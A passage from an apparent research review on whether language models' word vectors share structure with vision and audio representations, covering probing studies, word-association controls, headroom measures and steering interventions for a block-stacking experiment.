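In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, Ngo and Kim (2024) did a similar experiment with sound recordings. They used 100 kinds of sound, such as female speech, bass guitar and dishes, with at least 117 recordings of each. They trained a linear probe on 70 kinds and tested it on the other 30, again with five random splits. For each test recording, the probe ranked 144 names, and an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the first three. Guessing would score 2.1%.

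Their probe has two matrices. One projects word vectors and the other projects sound vectors into a common space, where the probe compares them by cosine similarity. Training minimises this loss for each word t and its sound s:

loss = −sim(t, s)/τ + log Σ exp(sim(t, s′)/τ)

The sum is over randomly chosen sounds s′ of other kinds. The first term falls as the word moves closer to its own sound, and the second falls as the word moves away from the others. A smaller τ puts more weight on the closest wrong sounds. The probe was more than 97% accurate on most of the kinds it was trained on, so only the results on held-out kinds are informative.

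Ngo and Kim got each word's vector by putting the word in the same short phrase, such as "the sound of harp". This avoids the problem with the stacking sentences, where neighbouring words can reveal the answer. They also included static word vectors. The table gives some of their scores.

| Text model | AudioMAE | AudioMAE, fine-tuned | PaSST | PANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
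| LLaMA-7B | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| BERT | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| GloVe (larger version) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The scores were 0.01 to 0.04 with shuffled word vectors and 0.01 to 0.03 with untrained networks. Most of the scores in the table are clearly higher, so the readout claim holds for at least some sounds. But GloVe reaches 0.21 without processing any sentence, and GPT-2 XL scores only 0.04 higher, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores. BERT scores lower than GloVe. Word association could therefore account for most of the probe's results.

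The choice of audio model affected the scores more than the choice of language model. AudioMAE learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of recordings. PaSST, PANN and a fine-tuned version of AudioMAE all learned from labels people had given to sounds. The best score without labels in Ngo and Kim's test was 0.10. PaSST had trained on the labels of the collection they used for testing, so its training included the 30 kinds of sound held out from the probe. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) also reports that another audio model, BEATs, matched language models much better after training on labels. Labels do not guarantee a high score, though, since PANN trained on them and scored lowest. Ngo and Kim suggest that its older design or its use of raw sound waves may be responsible.

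With PaSST, the linear probe averaged 0.20 across all the text models, a nonlinear probe averaged 0.16, and a rotation averaged 0.17. Since the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one, the weaker result is not due to the linear probe being too simple. Most of the match remains under a rotation, which keeps distances fixed.

Results for individual sounds varied widely. In one split with GPT-2 XL and PaSST, the right name was among the first three for 98% of recordings of female speech. For bass drums, it was among the first three 91% of the time but came first only 2%. The closest kinds in the training set were "drum kit" and "snare drum", so the probe apparently distinguished drums from other sounds but not bass drums from other drums. With PANN, only bass guitar, stream and zipper had exact scores above zero in the split that Ngo and Kim show. Harp, wind and walking scored zero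 even with three answers allowed.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Both studies used language models from 2023 or earlier. Within each family, larger models tended to do better, and Li and colleagues saw no sign that this improvement was levelling off. In 2024 Huh and three co-authors proposed a general version of the idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Much of their evidence came from mutual nearest neighbours among 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Stronger language models shared more of these neighbours with the image model.

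In April 2026 Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items and found the drop from 0.135 to 0.008 described in the previous section. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what random neighbours would give, but scoring above chance is not evidence of convergence, because two copies of the same representation would agree completely however many items were compared. Most of the matches remaining in the large collections were near-duplicate pictures the researchers had failed to remove.

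Poor captions might have caused the drop, so Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write a description of about 500 words for each of a million images. Agreement was higher with these descriptions, but it still fell as the collection grew. They saw the same pattern with other vision and language models, and with video and audio collections of up to 100,000 items.

They also tested whether newer language models continue the trend. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the models from the 2024 study predicted the newer models' agreement with images less accurately than the newer models' average would have. On two simpler measures of language ability, the trend partly continued. For audio, the trend was flat even in a small collection, possibly because the captions were so brief.

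Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reached a more favourable conclusion in November. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a recent vision model trained without text, and correlated each language model's agreement with DINOv3 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with DOCCI, a collection of long, detailed captions that people wrote. When a language model shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. The pictures were the same, so the result seems to depend on how well the captions describe the pictures, not on how long they are. Agreement also correlated with scores on a science test, at 0.73, but not significantly with scores on a test of mathematical word problems.

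The two studies broadly agree that the trend is weak with the Wikipedia captions, but they disagree about why. Koepke and colleagues conclude that agreement levels off in recent models, while Herbst and colleagues conclude that uninformative captions hide an increase. The DOCCI results are good evidence that captions are part of the explanation, but they don't rule out levelling off, because a correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest ones have stopped improving. To settle this, someone would need to fit the trend to older models, using good captions, and check whether it predicts the results for newer ones.

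The two results do not conflict on fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues did not test it. They used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, about 1% of the collection. At that share, Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement grows with stronger models. Both results could be true if stronger language models agree more with vision models about broad categories, but not more about the differences within them.

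Herbst and colleagues report that separately trained vision and language models scored just over 0.3 with good captions, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, also scored about 0.3, so a moderate score doesn't mean that a system will be bad at matching pictures with text.

One caption can also make two models look less alike than they are. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, measured this with several captions for each scene. The measure was linear CKA, which compares how two sets of vectors vary together and runs from 0 to 1. Under Kutlu's assumptions, the observed score is a product:

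observed score = score for average vectors × image reliability × text reliability

Reliability is 1 if every caption of a scene gives the same vector and lower if the vectors vary. If the average vectors match at 0.5 and text reliability is 0.6, a single caption's vector matches at 0.3. Correcting for reliability can change which model looks best. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter model tested. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on a collection of video clips. Larger Pythia models had lower raw scores, mainly because their vectors varied more between captions of the same scene. A trend with model size can therefore reflect how sensitive models are to wording.

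### Can any linear map be exact?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argued in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026) that a linear map cannot fully match words to pictures. They proved that an exact linear map exists only if every sum that holds in the first space also holds in the second. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the words, the same must be true of the pictures. They then tested 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models placed the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time.

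This counts against a perfect match, but real analogies hold only approximately, so the proof does not rule out a useful approximate map. Sums that hold for words but fail for pictures rule out an exact map from words to pictures, the direction used in the stacking experiment, but not one from pictures to words, the direction used in Li and colleagues' study. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment is likely.

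The other experiment connected a vision model to a language model using an adapter trained without any examples of certain concepts. Both models had already learned these concepts separately. In a small captioning system, the right word appeared for 1.2% of the pictures, compared with 84% when the adapter's training data included the concepts. In a system with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 21.5% and 87%. One description called a pizza "a large, round pie with a crust", and another called an umbrella a colourful kite. These answers are wrong but close, like "wrench" for a carabiner.

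*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a more encouraging demonstration. A single rotation, fitted on 30,000 captioned pictures, let a language model trained only on text describe new photographs, with outputs such as "A surfer riding a wave on a surfboard". But these are selected examples, and the 30,000 captions probably mention many surfers, so the demonstration doesn't test held-out concepts.

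### Right category or right object

Much of the disagreement comes from tests that cannot distinguish finding the right category from finding the right object. Suppose there are 100 candidates in ten categories of ten, such as tools, fruits and drums. A map always finds the right category but chooses at random within it. Its scores would be:

| Test | This map | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right object is nearest, 100 candidates | 10% | 1% |
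| Right object is among the 10 nearest | 100% | 10% |
| Right object beats a random wrong one | 95% | 50% |
| Right object is nearest, only its own category as candidates | 10% | 10% |

Only the last test shows that the map contains no information about individual objects. Adding thousands of unrelated words as candidates doesn't show this, because category information alone is enough to rule them out. The tester needs candidates close to the right answer, such as a snare drum when the answer is a bass drum, and should report scores within and across categories separately.

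He and colleagues offer some evidence of finer agreement. When they compared pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, the pictures people preferred also matched the prompt better in the models' vectors. But a rejected picture may lack something the prompt mentions, so this test also needs pictures that differ only in detail. One of Koepke and colleagues' own results complicates the view that the two kinds of model differ mainly in detail. They correlated the distances between pictures with the distances between their long captions. The correlation reached 77 to 85% of the level that vision models reach with one another within single categories, but only 51 to 58% across all pictures.

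In the stacking experiment, a finer test would measure whether the vector for "egg" maps nearer to eggs than to spheres and capsules, which also roll. The tester would first have to check that the object network can tell these shapes apart. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's network only confused flat shapes with other flat shapes, or round shapes with other round ones, so some comparisons between similar shapes may fail because of the object space, regardless of what the word vectors contain.

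## Controls that separate world structure from word association

Even if a map put "egg" nearer to eggs than to spheres, that would not show how the language model came to separate the words "egg" and "sphere". It could have done so through word association alone, since people write about similar things in similar terms.

Word association is the main alternative explanation to shared structure, and researchers can test it. If word association is enough to explain the results, vectors that capture only word association should map onto object spaces about as well as a transformer's vectors do.

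### Places, dates and static vectors

Barenholtz made this comparison for place names and dates, using data from a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark. They had used ridge regression on Llama-2's vectors to predict the locations of 39,585 places and the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. Barenholtz kept their method and their split into training and test items. For place names, averaged static vectors accounted for a good part of Llama-2's score. For year of death, they reached an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the type of vector, and Llama-2-7B reached 0.78.

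The table also includes Barenholtz's entity vectors, which are static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries from a system named Wikipedia2Vec. The table covers only the test items that have an entity vector, and these items are easier than the rest for every method. Where there are two R² values, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude. The errors are medians.

| Vectors | Places, R² | Places, error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, error |
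|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on places and come close to Llama-2's on dates. However, their typical error on places is twice as large as Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot. Pythia presumably places most names more accurately but makes more of these very large errors.

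R² is also a poor measure of fine detail here, because almost all the variation lies between countries and between centuries. A predictor that put every town at the average position of its country's towns would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. One that used only the century in which a person died would score 1.00 after rounding. To measure detail, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted positions and correlated what remained. The correlations for Llama-2-7B were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method scored above 0.14. Most of Llama-2's advantage therefore came from getting the country or century right. Richer word associations would be expected to help with this, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people write about them in the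 same terms.

A further analysis gave a result more favourable to the transformers. Probes are trained to minimise total error, and getting positions within a country right reduces that error little, since those positions make up only 3 to 4% of the variation. Barenholtz therefore removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that a linear rule could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's vectors therefore contain some geographic detail that averaged word vectors do not account for, although entity vectors might account for more of it.

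In all these tests, the probe had trained on other places from the same parts of the world. Barenholtz also left each of five continents out of the training data in turn. R² then fell below zero for every method, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every place the same average position. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its probe missed the longitude of a typical American place by about 152 degrees. When Barenholtz left out blocks of death years instead, the transformers kept a small advantage, with Llama-2 scoring 0.19 and Pythia 0.11 while the static vectors stayed below zero.

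The probe's failure on continents left out of its training means that a high score on a random selection of places is poor evidence of a single coordinate system covering the globe. The failure doesn't prove that Llama-2 lacks a map of the world, because a probe trained without American places has no data showing which direction in the vector space corresponds to America.

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot distinguish a model of the world from word association, not that language models lack such a model. The study's largest transformer had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better on the harder tests. The entity vectors also had two advantages. They came with the right place or person already identified, which a transformer has to work out from the name, and they came from Wikipedia, the source of the data. The simpler static vectors, however, probably understate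 what word association can do, because averaging the words in a name ignores their order.

### How word counts can produce a map

No single word gives a place's coordinates, but counts of neighbouring words contain many weak clues that a probe can combine. Barenholtz looked for the words whose static vectors were most similar to those of place names in each direction. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to the names of American universities such as "purdue", and southern ones to words such as "dengue".

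*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives a mathematical account of why the clues add up to an orderly shape. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect choose vectors so that the dot product of two words matches how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

association of i and j ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs overall. The researchers assume that, for words such as the months, the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are in time. Word counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well.

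Suppose, for example, that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these dot products. They form a square with the seasons in the order of the year, even though the only input was a table of word associations.

With more words, the square becomes a circle. The researchers proved that when words are evenly spaced around a cycle, as months are, each coordinate of their vectors is a sine or cosine wave of the word's position. Slow waves usually have the largest amplitudes. Historical years do not form a cycle, so their vectors lie along an open curve. A linear probe can add several such waves together to approximate a word's position, which explains why it can recover a year or a latitude. A calculation using only the distances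 between US states reproduced the broad pattern of the states' vectors, both in static vectors and in a language model's.

The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted every count of one month occurring near another and computed the vectors again. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Other seasonal words preserve the circle, since "ski" tends to occur near "December" and "beach" near "August". The same would probably apply to stacking. If someone deleted every sentence that contains both "ball" and "roll", words such as "marble" and "downhill" would still link the two. So showing that two words never occurred together in the training text would not rule out word association.

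The proofs cover only static vectors. The researchers found similar shapes in large language models, but those models also adjust each word's vector to the sentence, which the theory does not yet explain.

### Whether the statistics already represent the world

The same theory strengthens the reply that word association is a record of the world. "Ski" and "December" occur together because both depend on the time of year. The researchers model this by giving each word a season in which it is most common, and show that word counts are enough to recover the order of those seasons. A system that has recovered the cause of the word counts has learned something about the world as well as about words. The researchers write that models trained only on text "develop a form of perceptual grounding" when they arrange colours in a wheel.

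But the reply applies to GloVe as much as to a transformer, so it cannot show that a transformer has learned more than GloVe has. It also holds only to the extent that the way people use words matches the facts. For example, a probe that predicts longitude partly from British spelling will tend to place Jamaica, which uses British spelling, too far east.

The test is most informative when the wording and the facts disagree. Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location or date differs from what one would expect from their names. The stacking experiment can include similar cases, such as a sentence about a sphere that contains the word "flat".

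### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To say how much a transformer adds, one needs a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, pairs the floor that simple inputs can reach with a ceiling, the best score possible with the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. For a quantity T and simple inputs O,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The numerator is the average variation in T that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

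share = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this calculation to Gurnee and Tegmark's data, using only the spelling of each name as the simple input. The program counted every run of two to four characters and learned to predict coordinates or dates from the counts. For places around the world, spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61, while Llama-2-70B had scored 0.91. With a ceiling of 1, the model's share of the possible improvement over spelling is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 = 0.77. For places in New York City, the share is (0.36 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.04.

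| Names | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
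| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling is a poor explanation for the world and US results. It can explain the New York result, because many of the names include a borough or a number that indicates the location.

These shares are approximate. Working out where a city is from its name takes outside knowledge, so Garg could not estimate the ceiling and instead set it to the highest possible value, which can only lower a positive share. A better way of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower the share further.

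The choice of floor can matter more than either problem. With Barenholtz's entity vectors as the floor, Llama-2-7B's share is (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.48 for latitude and (0.82 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.10 for year of death. The test items differ somewhat from Garg's, and entity vectors are not a floor in his strict sense because they include information that is not in the name. Still, Llama-2-7B clearly adds a good deal of information beyond the spelling of a person's name, but very little beyond the word associations of the correct person.

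A low ceiling can also make a transformer look as if it has failed. In one of Garg's controlled experiments, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of headroom rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

Some claims pass the test easily. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by flipping them. Garg's floor, which used who had placed each disc and when but ignored the flips, identified a square's state 81% of the time. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. A linear probe that labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% and recovered 0.92 of the headroom. The same network can fail if the researcher describes the target differently. A linear probe that labelled the discs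 black or white reached only 74%, below that target's floor of 80%.

### Random labels and untrained networks

Two older controls deal with other ways a probe can succeed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much a probe learns by memorising words one at a time. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 grammatical categories each word had in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these categories only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

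A linear probe got 97.2% of the real categories right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have done almost as well by memorising.

The random-label control detects memorisation by the probe, but not word association. Static vectors can also be selective, because real categories, unlike random ones, follow the similarities between words. Testing on held-out words already provides much of the same protection, since a probe cannot memorise a random label for a word outside its training set. Random labels are more useful for checking hints, where the tested word is in the training pairs.

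Researchers have also criticised how the control works. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table would solve the control task without any training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on the random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights, so these scores depend on the vectors as well as the probe. The control is still in use, and Barez and colleagues describe it as a baseline in their 2026 survey.

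The other control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) used one to find out what training adds, and *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained network performed very well on several tests of sentence properties. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still identify words from the vectors and learn the task from them.

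Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same basic word vectors. A linear probe identified grammatical categories about as accurately with ELMo (96.6%) as with the untrained network (96.3%), so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. The probe's selectivity was higher with ELMo (31.4 compared with 20.6), which means it relied less on recognising individual words.

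*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that appeared to track the people's emotions. In a similar example from the paper, a simple probe could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using a BERT model with random weights. The paper also lists milder alternatives to randomising the whole network, such as resetting some of its blocks or using a version from partway through training.

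If a trained model outperforms an untrained network, training mattered. But a fully random network has learned nothing about which words occur together, so the comparison can't show whether training taught the model anything beyond word associations.

### A procedure for the stacking experiment

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy report none of these controls. Each one could use the existing object space and would require changing only the word vectors or the training pairs.

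A natural first control is to fit the same ridge regression from static GloVe vectors for the object names to the object space, and then use it to map "flat", "round", "stack" and "roll". If GloVe vectors place as many words correctly as BERT or ALBERT vectors do, word association is enough to explain the result. If they place fewer, the transformer has added something, but this could still be information from the rest of the sentence. To check, the researcher can represent each occurrence of a word by the average static vector of its whole sentence. If that average does as well as the transformer vector, the neighbouring words are enough to explain the transformer's advantage over GloVe.

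With one static vector per word, the five word pairs would give only ten results, so a useful comparison needs many more property words, perhaps "level", "wobbly", "slide" and "topple". Suppose GloVe placed 75% of them correctly and ALBERT 90%. The ceiling is close to 1, because the object network never confused flat objects with round ones, so ALBERT would close (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6 of the gap between GloVe and the ceiling.

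The next control uses shuffled pairs. The researcher matches the object names with the wrong objects, fits the map again, and scores it against the true answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a control of this kind, with shuffled labels in training and correct labels in testing. If the map fitted to the real pairs scores no better than the one fitted to shuffled pairs, it has not recovered any information about the objects from the word vectors. If it scores clearly better, the claim that it recovers such information still holds, but word association could explain the result.

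This test is weaker than it looks because there are so few object names. Leaving aside cones and cylinders, there are four flat types and three round ones, so there are only 35 ways to choose which three of the seven names go with the round types. One of the 35 is correct, and another 12 get two of the three round names right. Even the best possible result, in which the correct choice beats all the others, would happen by luck about one time in 35.

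To separate a word from its sentence, the researcher can change which object the sentence names. "The sphere rests on something flat" is a true sentence that puts "flat" next to the wrong shape. Suppose the mapped words fall on a line from −1, where the round objects are, to +1, where the flat ones are. These positions are invented:

| Word | Sentence names a cube | Sentence names a sphere |
|---|---|---|
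| "flat" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "round" | −0.1 | −0.7 |

On average, "flat" is at 0.5 and "round" at −0.4, so the word accounts for a difference of 0.9. Sentences about cubes average 0.35 and those about spheres −0.25, so the named object accounts for 0.6. If the sentences only described cubes as flat and spheres as round, there would be a single difference of 1.5 and no way to tell how much came from the word and how much from the object. If almost all the difference followed the named object, the original result would mostly reflect the object's name in the sentence. Both word association and shared structure predict that the vector for "flat" would resemble those for flat-sided objects whichever object the sentence named, which is what we would see if almost all the difference followed the word.

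Sentences that name no object are also useful controls, but deleting the name is not enough. Barenholtz tested static vectors on short stories about twelve emotions, whose writer was told never to name the emotion. The vectors still identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess, because the other words in the stories indicated it. The words in "It wobbled and tumbled off again" also hint at the object. A fixed phrase such as "the meaning of the word flat" avoids this problem.

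Running the sentences through BERT with random weights is another way to check whether they reveal the answer. This model has learned no associations between words, so if its vectors for "flat" consistently map to the flat objects and those for "round" to the round ones, the information must have come from the surrounding words. Random weights mix neighbouring words differently from trained ones, so this test can show that the sentences reveal the answer but not how much they contributed to the original scores.

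The hardest control leaves out a whole family of shapes from training, as Barenholtz did with continents. Leaving out every round shape would probably be too severe, because ridge regression builds each mapped word from the training objects. If those are all flat, it can map "sphere" to the round region only by extrapolating. A success would be impressive, and it would favour shared structure if static vectors failed the same test, but a failure would be weak evidence against shared structure.

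A fairer version leaves out eggs and capsules but keeps spheres. The map should then send both missing names to the round region, but static vectors can probably do that too. If the object space separates eggs from capsules, a more informative test is whether "egg" lands nearest to the eggs and "capsule" nearest to the capsules. If a transformer succeeds with neutral sentences and static vectors fail, the result favours shared structure. However, in most text a capsule is a pill or a spacecraft, so the static vector for "capsule" mixes several meanings, and a transformer could do better merely by picking the right one. A fair baseline would be a static vector computed only from passages about shapes, much as the entity vectors in the geography test belonged to one particular town.

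## Testing whether the model uses what the map reads

Suppose that in the capsule test, a transformer's vectors for "egg" and "capsule" each mapped nearest to the right objects where static vectors failed. That would favour shared structure, but it would not test whether the model uses what the map reads. The model runs the same way with or without the map, and the map may rely on information that no later layer uses.

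### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks they used only sentences with a main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still correctly identified the tense, past or present, from these networks' vectors 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 60 to 63%.

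The same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, removed the directions it used from every vector, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always giving the most common answer. A probe could detect whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, but removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing the word's part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

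An intervention tests only the part of the model that runs after it. These deletions were made at BERT's last layer, so BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Changing "ball" while the model runs

For the stacking experiment, the equivalent test would be to move the vector for "ball" in the direction that corresponds to going from round to flat under the map, and check whether the model then predicts stacking instead of rolling. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy did not try this, but BERT would suit it because it fills in blanks. A researcher could give it the sentence "She set the ball on the block and it ___" and compare the probabilities of "stayed" and "rolled".

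Their existing map would not work here because they fitted it to the sum of the last four layers, a sum that never occurs inside the running model. The researcher needs to fit a new map at a single layer, well before the end. BERT makes its prediction from the vector at the blank, which receives information about the ball only through attention, so changing the vector at "ball" after the last attention step would have no effect.

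Take layer 6 of BERT's 12, and let g be the average vector of the flat objects minus the average vector of the round ones. The dot product of g with a mapped word gives the word's position on a scale from round to flat:

position = g · (Wx + b)

This rises fastest when the word vector x moves along

v = Wᵀg

The flat and round averages are ‖g‖² apart on this scale, and adding a vector of length α along v moves a word by α‖v‖. The length that carries a word from the round average to the flat one is therefore

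α = ‖g‖² / ‖Wᵀg‖

In the earlier two-dimensional example with almost no penalty, g is 2, v is (2, 0) and α is 2. These values move a word from (−1, 0), the position of "sphere", to (1, 0), the position of "cube".

The researcher adds this vector to the vector for "ball" at layer 6 and lets layers 7 to 12 run as usual. Suppose BERT originally gave "rolled" a probability of 0.30 and "stayed" 0.03, and afterwards gives each 0.10. The logarithm of the ratio of "stayed" to "rolled" has risen from −2.3 to 0. If adding a random vector of the same length changes the probabilities only to 0.28 and 0.03, the logarithm rises by less than 0.1, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.

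*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) builds this control by drawing random vectors, rescaling them to the length of the real one, and averaging the results over five draws. It also checks for side effects, using questions about a third concept that the model answered correctly before the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but the model then got 21% of these questions wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction fitted on 200 questions had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 others, while two controls, a random direction and one at right angles to the fitted direction, each had an effect of less than one point.

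| Fitted direction | Random directions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Stayed" becomes much likelier | Little effect | Later layers use something along this direction |
| "Stayed" becomes much likelier | Similar effect | Any disturbance of this size may do it, so there is no evidence of use |
| Little effect | Little effect | Later layers may not use this direction, or may find the same information elsewhere |
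| All predictions become nonsense | Any effect | The added vector is probably too long |

Even the first outcome has a less interesting explanation. By the dual form of ridge regression, v is a weighted sum of the training words' vectors, here those for "cube", "sphere" and the other object names. Adding v may turn "ball" into something like "cube", so that BERT predicts "stayed" because people write about cubes that way. The researcher can check for this using sentences where flatness doesn't matter, such as one about throwing the ball to a friend. If BERT's predictions there also change to those it would make for a cube, the intervention has swapped the word rather than changed one property of the ball. And if static vectors support the same map, a successful intervention shows that the model uses the arrangement, but not that it goes beyond word association.

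A random direction is also a fairly weak control. In 768 dimensions it is almost at right angles to v, and the vectors of real words may differ so little along it that later layers barely respond. The difference between the vectors of two unrelated words, such as "cup" and "spoon", would be a stricter control.

Removing the direction instead tests whether the model needs it. If u is v rescaled to length 1, the vector without that direction is x − (x · u)u. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote. Removing it did not completely erase the original language, so a model can use a direction without depending on it alone.

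### The best direction for reading may be the wrong one to add

Suppose the first number in a word's vector is flatness plus the formality of the sentence, and the second is formality alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives flatness, so a good probe has the direction (1, −1). But making a word one unit flatter changes only the first number, so the vector to add is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would raise flatness by two units and also make the sentence less formal.

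*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, from one that corrects for this kind of overlap to the plain difference between two averages. The best direction for reading a concept differed from the best one for changing the output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Directions closer to the difference between averages worked better for changing the output. For the stacking test, that difference would be the average vector of the flat objects' names minus the average for the round ones.

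This doesn't always hold. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text, a difference between averages separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 for changing the output, and it also caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes scored above 0.65 in six of eight conditions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers more accurate, but none worked consistently on new questions. So a researcher who tries only Wᵀg and sees no effect has learned little about whether BERT uses flatness.

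### Interventions on spatial relations

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) ran interventions of this kind on spatial language in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly from the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B. This is weak evidence of a spatial model, because the probe may only have detected the word "above" in the sentence.

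They also argue that the relations form a three-dimensional space in which, for example, the vector for "above and right" is the sum of those for "above" and "right". In the model's full space, the average cosine similarity between such sums and the actual vectors was only 0.40. It rose to 0.99 after they reduced the space to two dimensions, which removed most of the difference between them.

For the intervention, the researchers asked the model where the object was and added a direction from the reduced space at the final token before its answer. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended relation.

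| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

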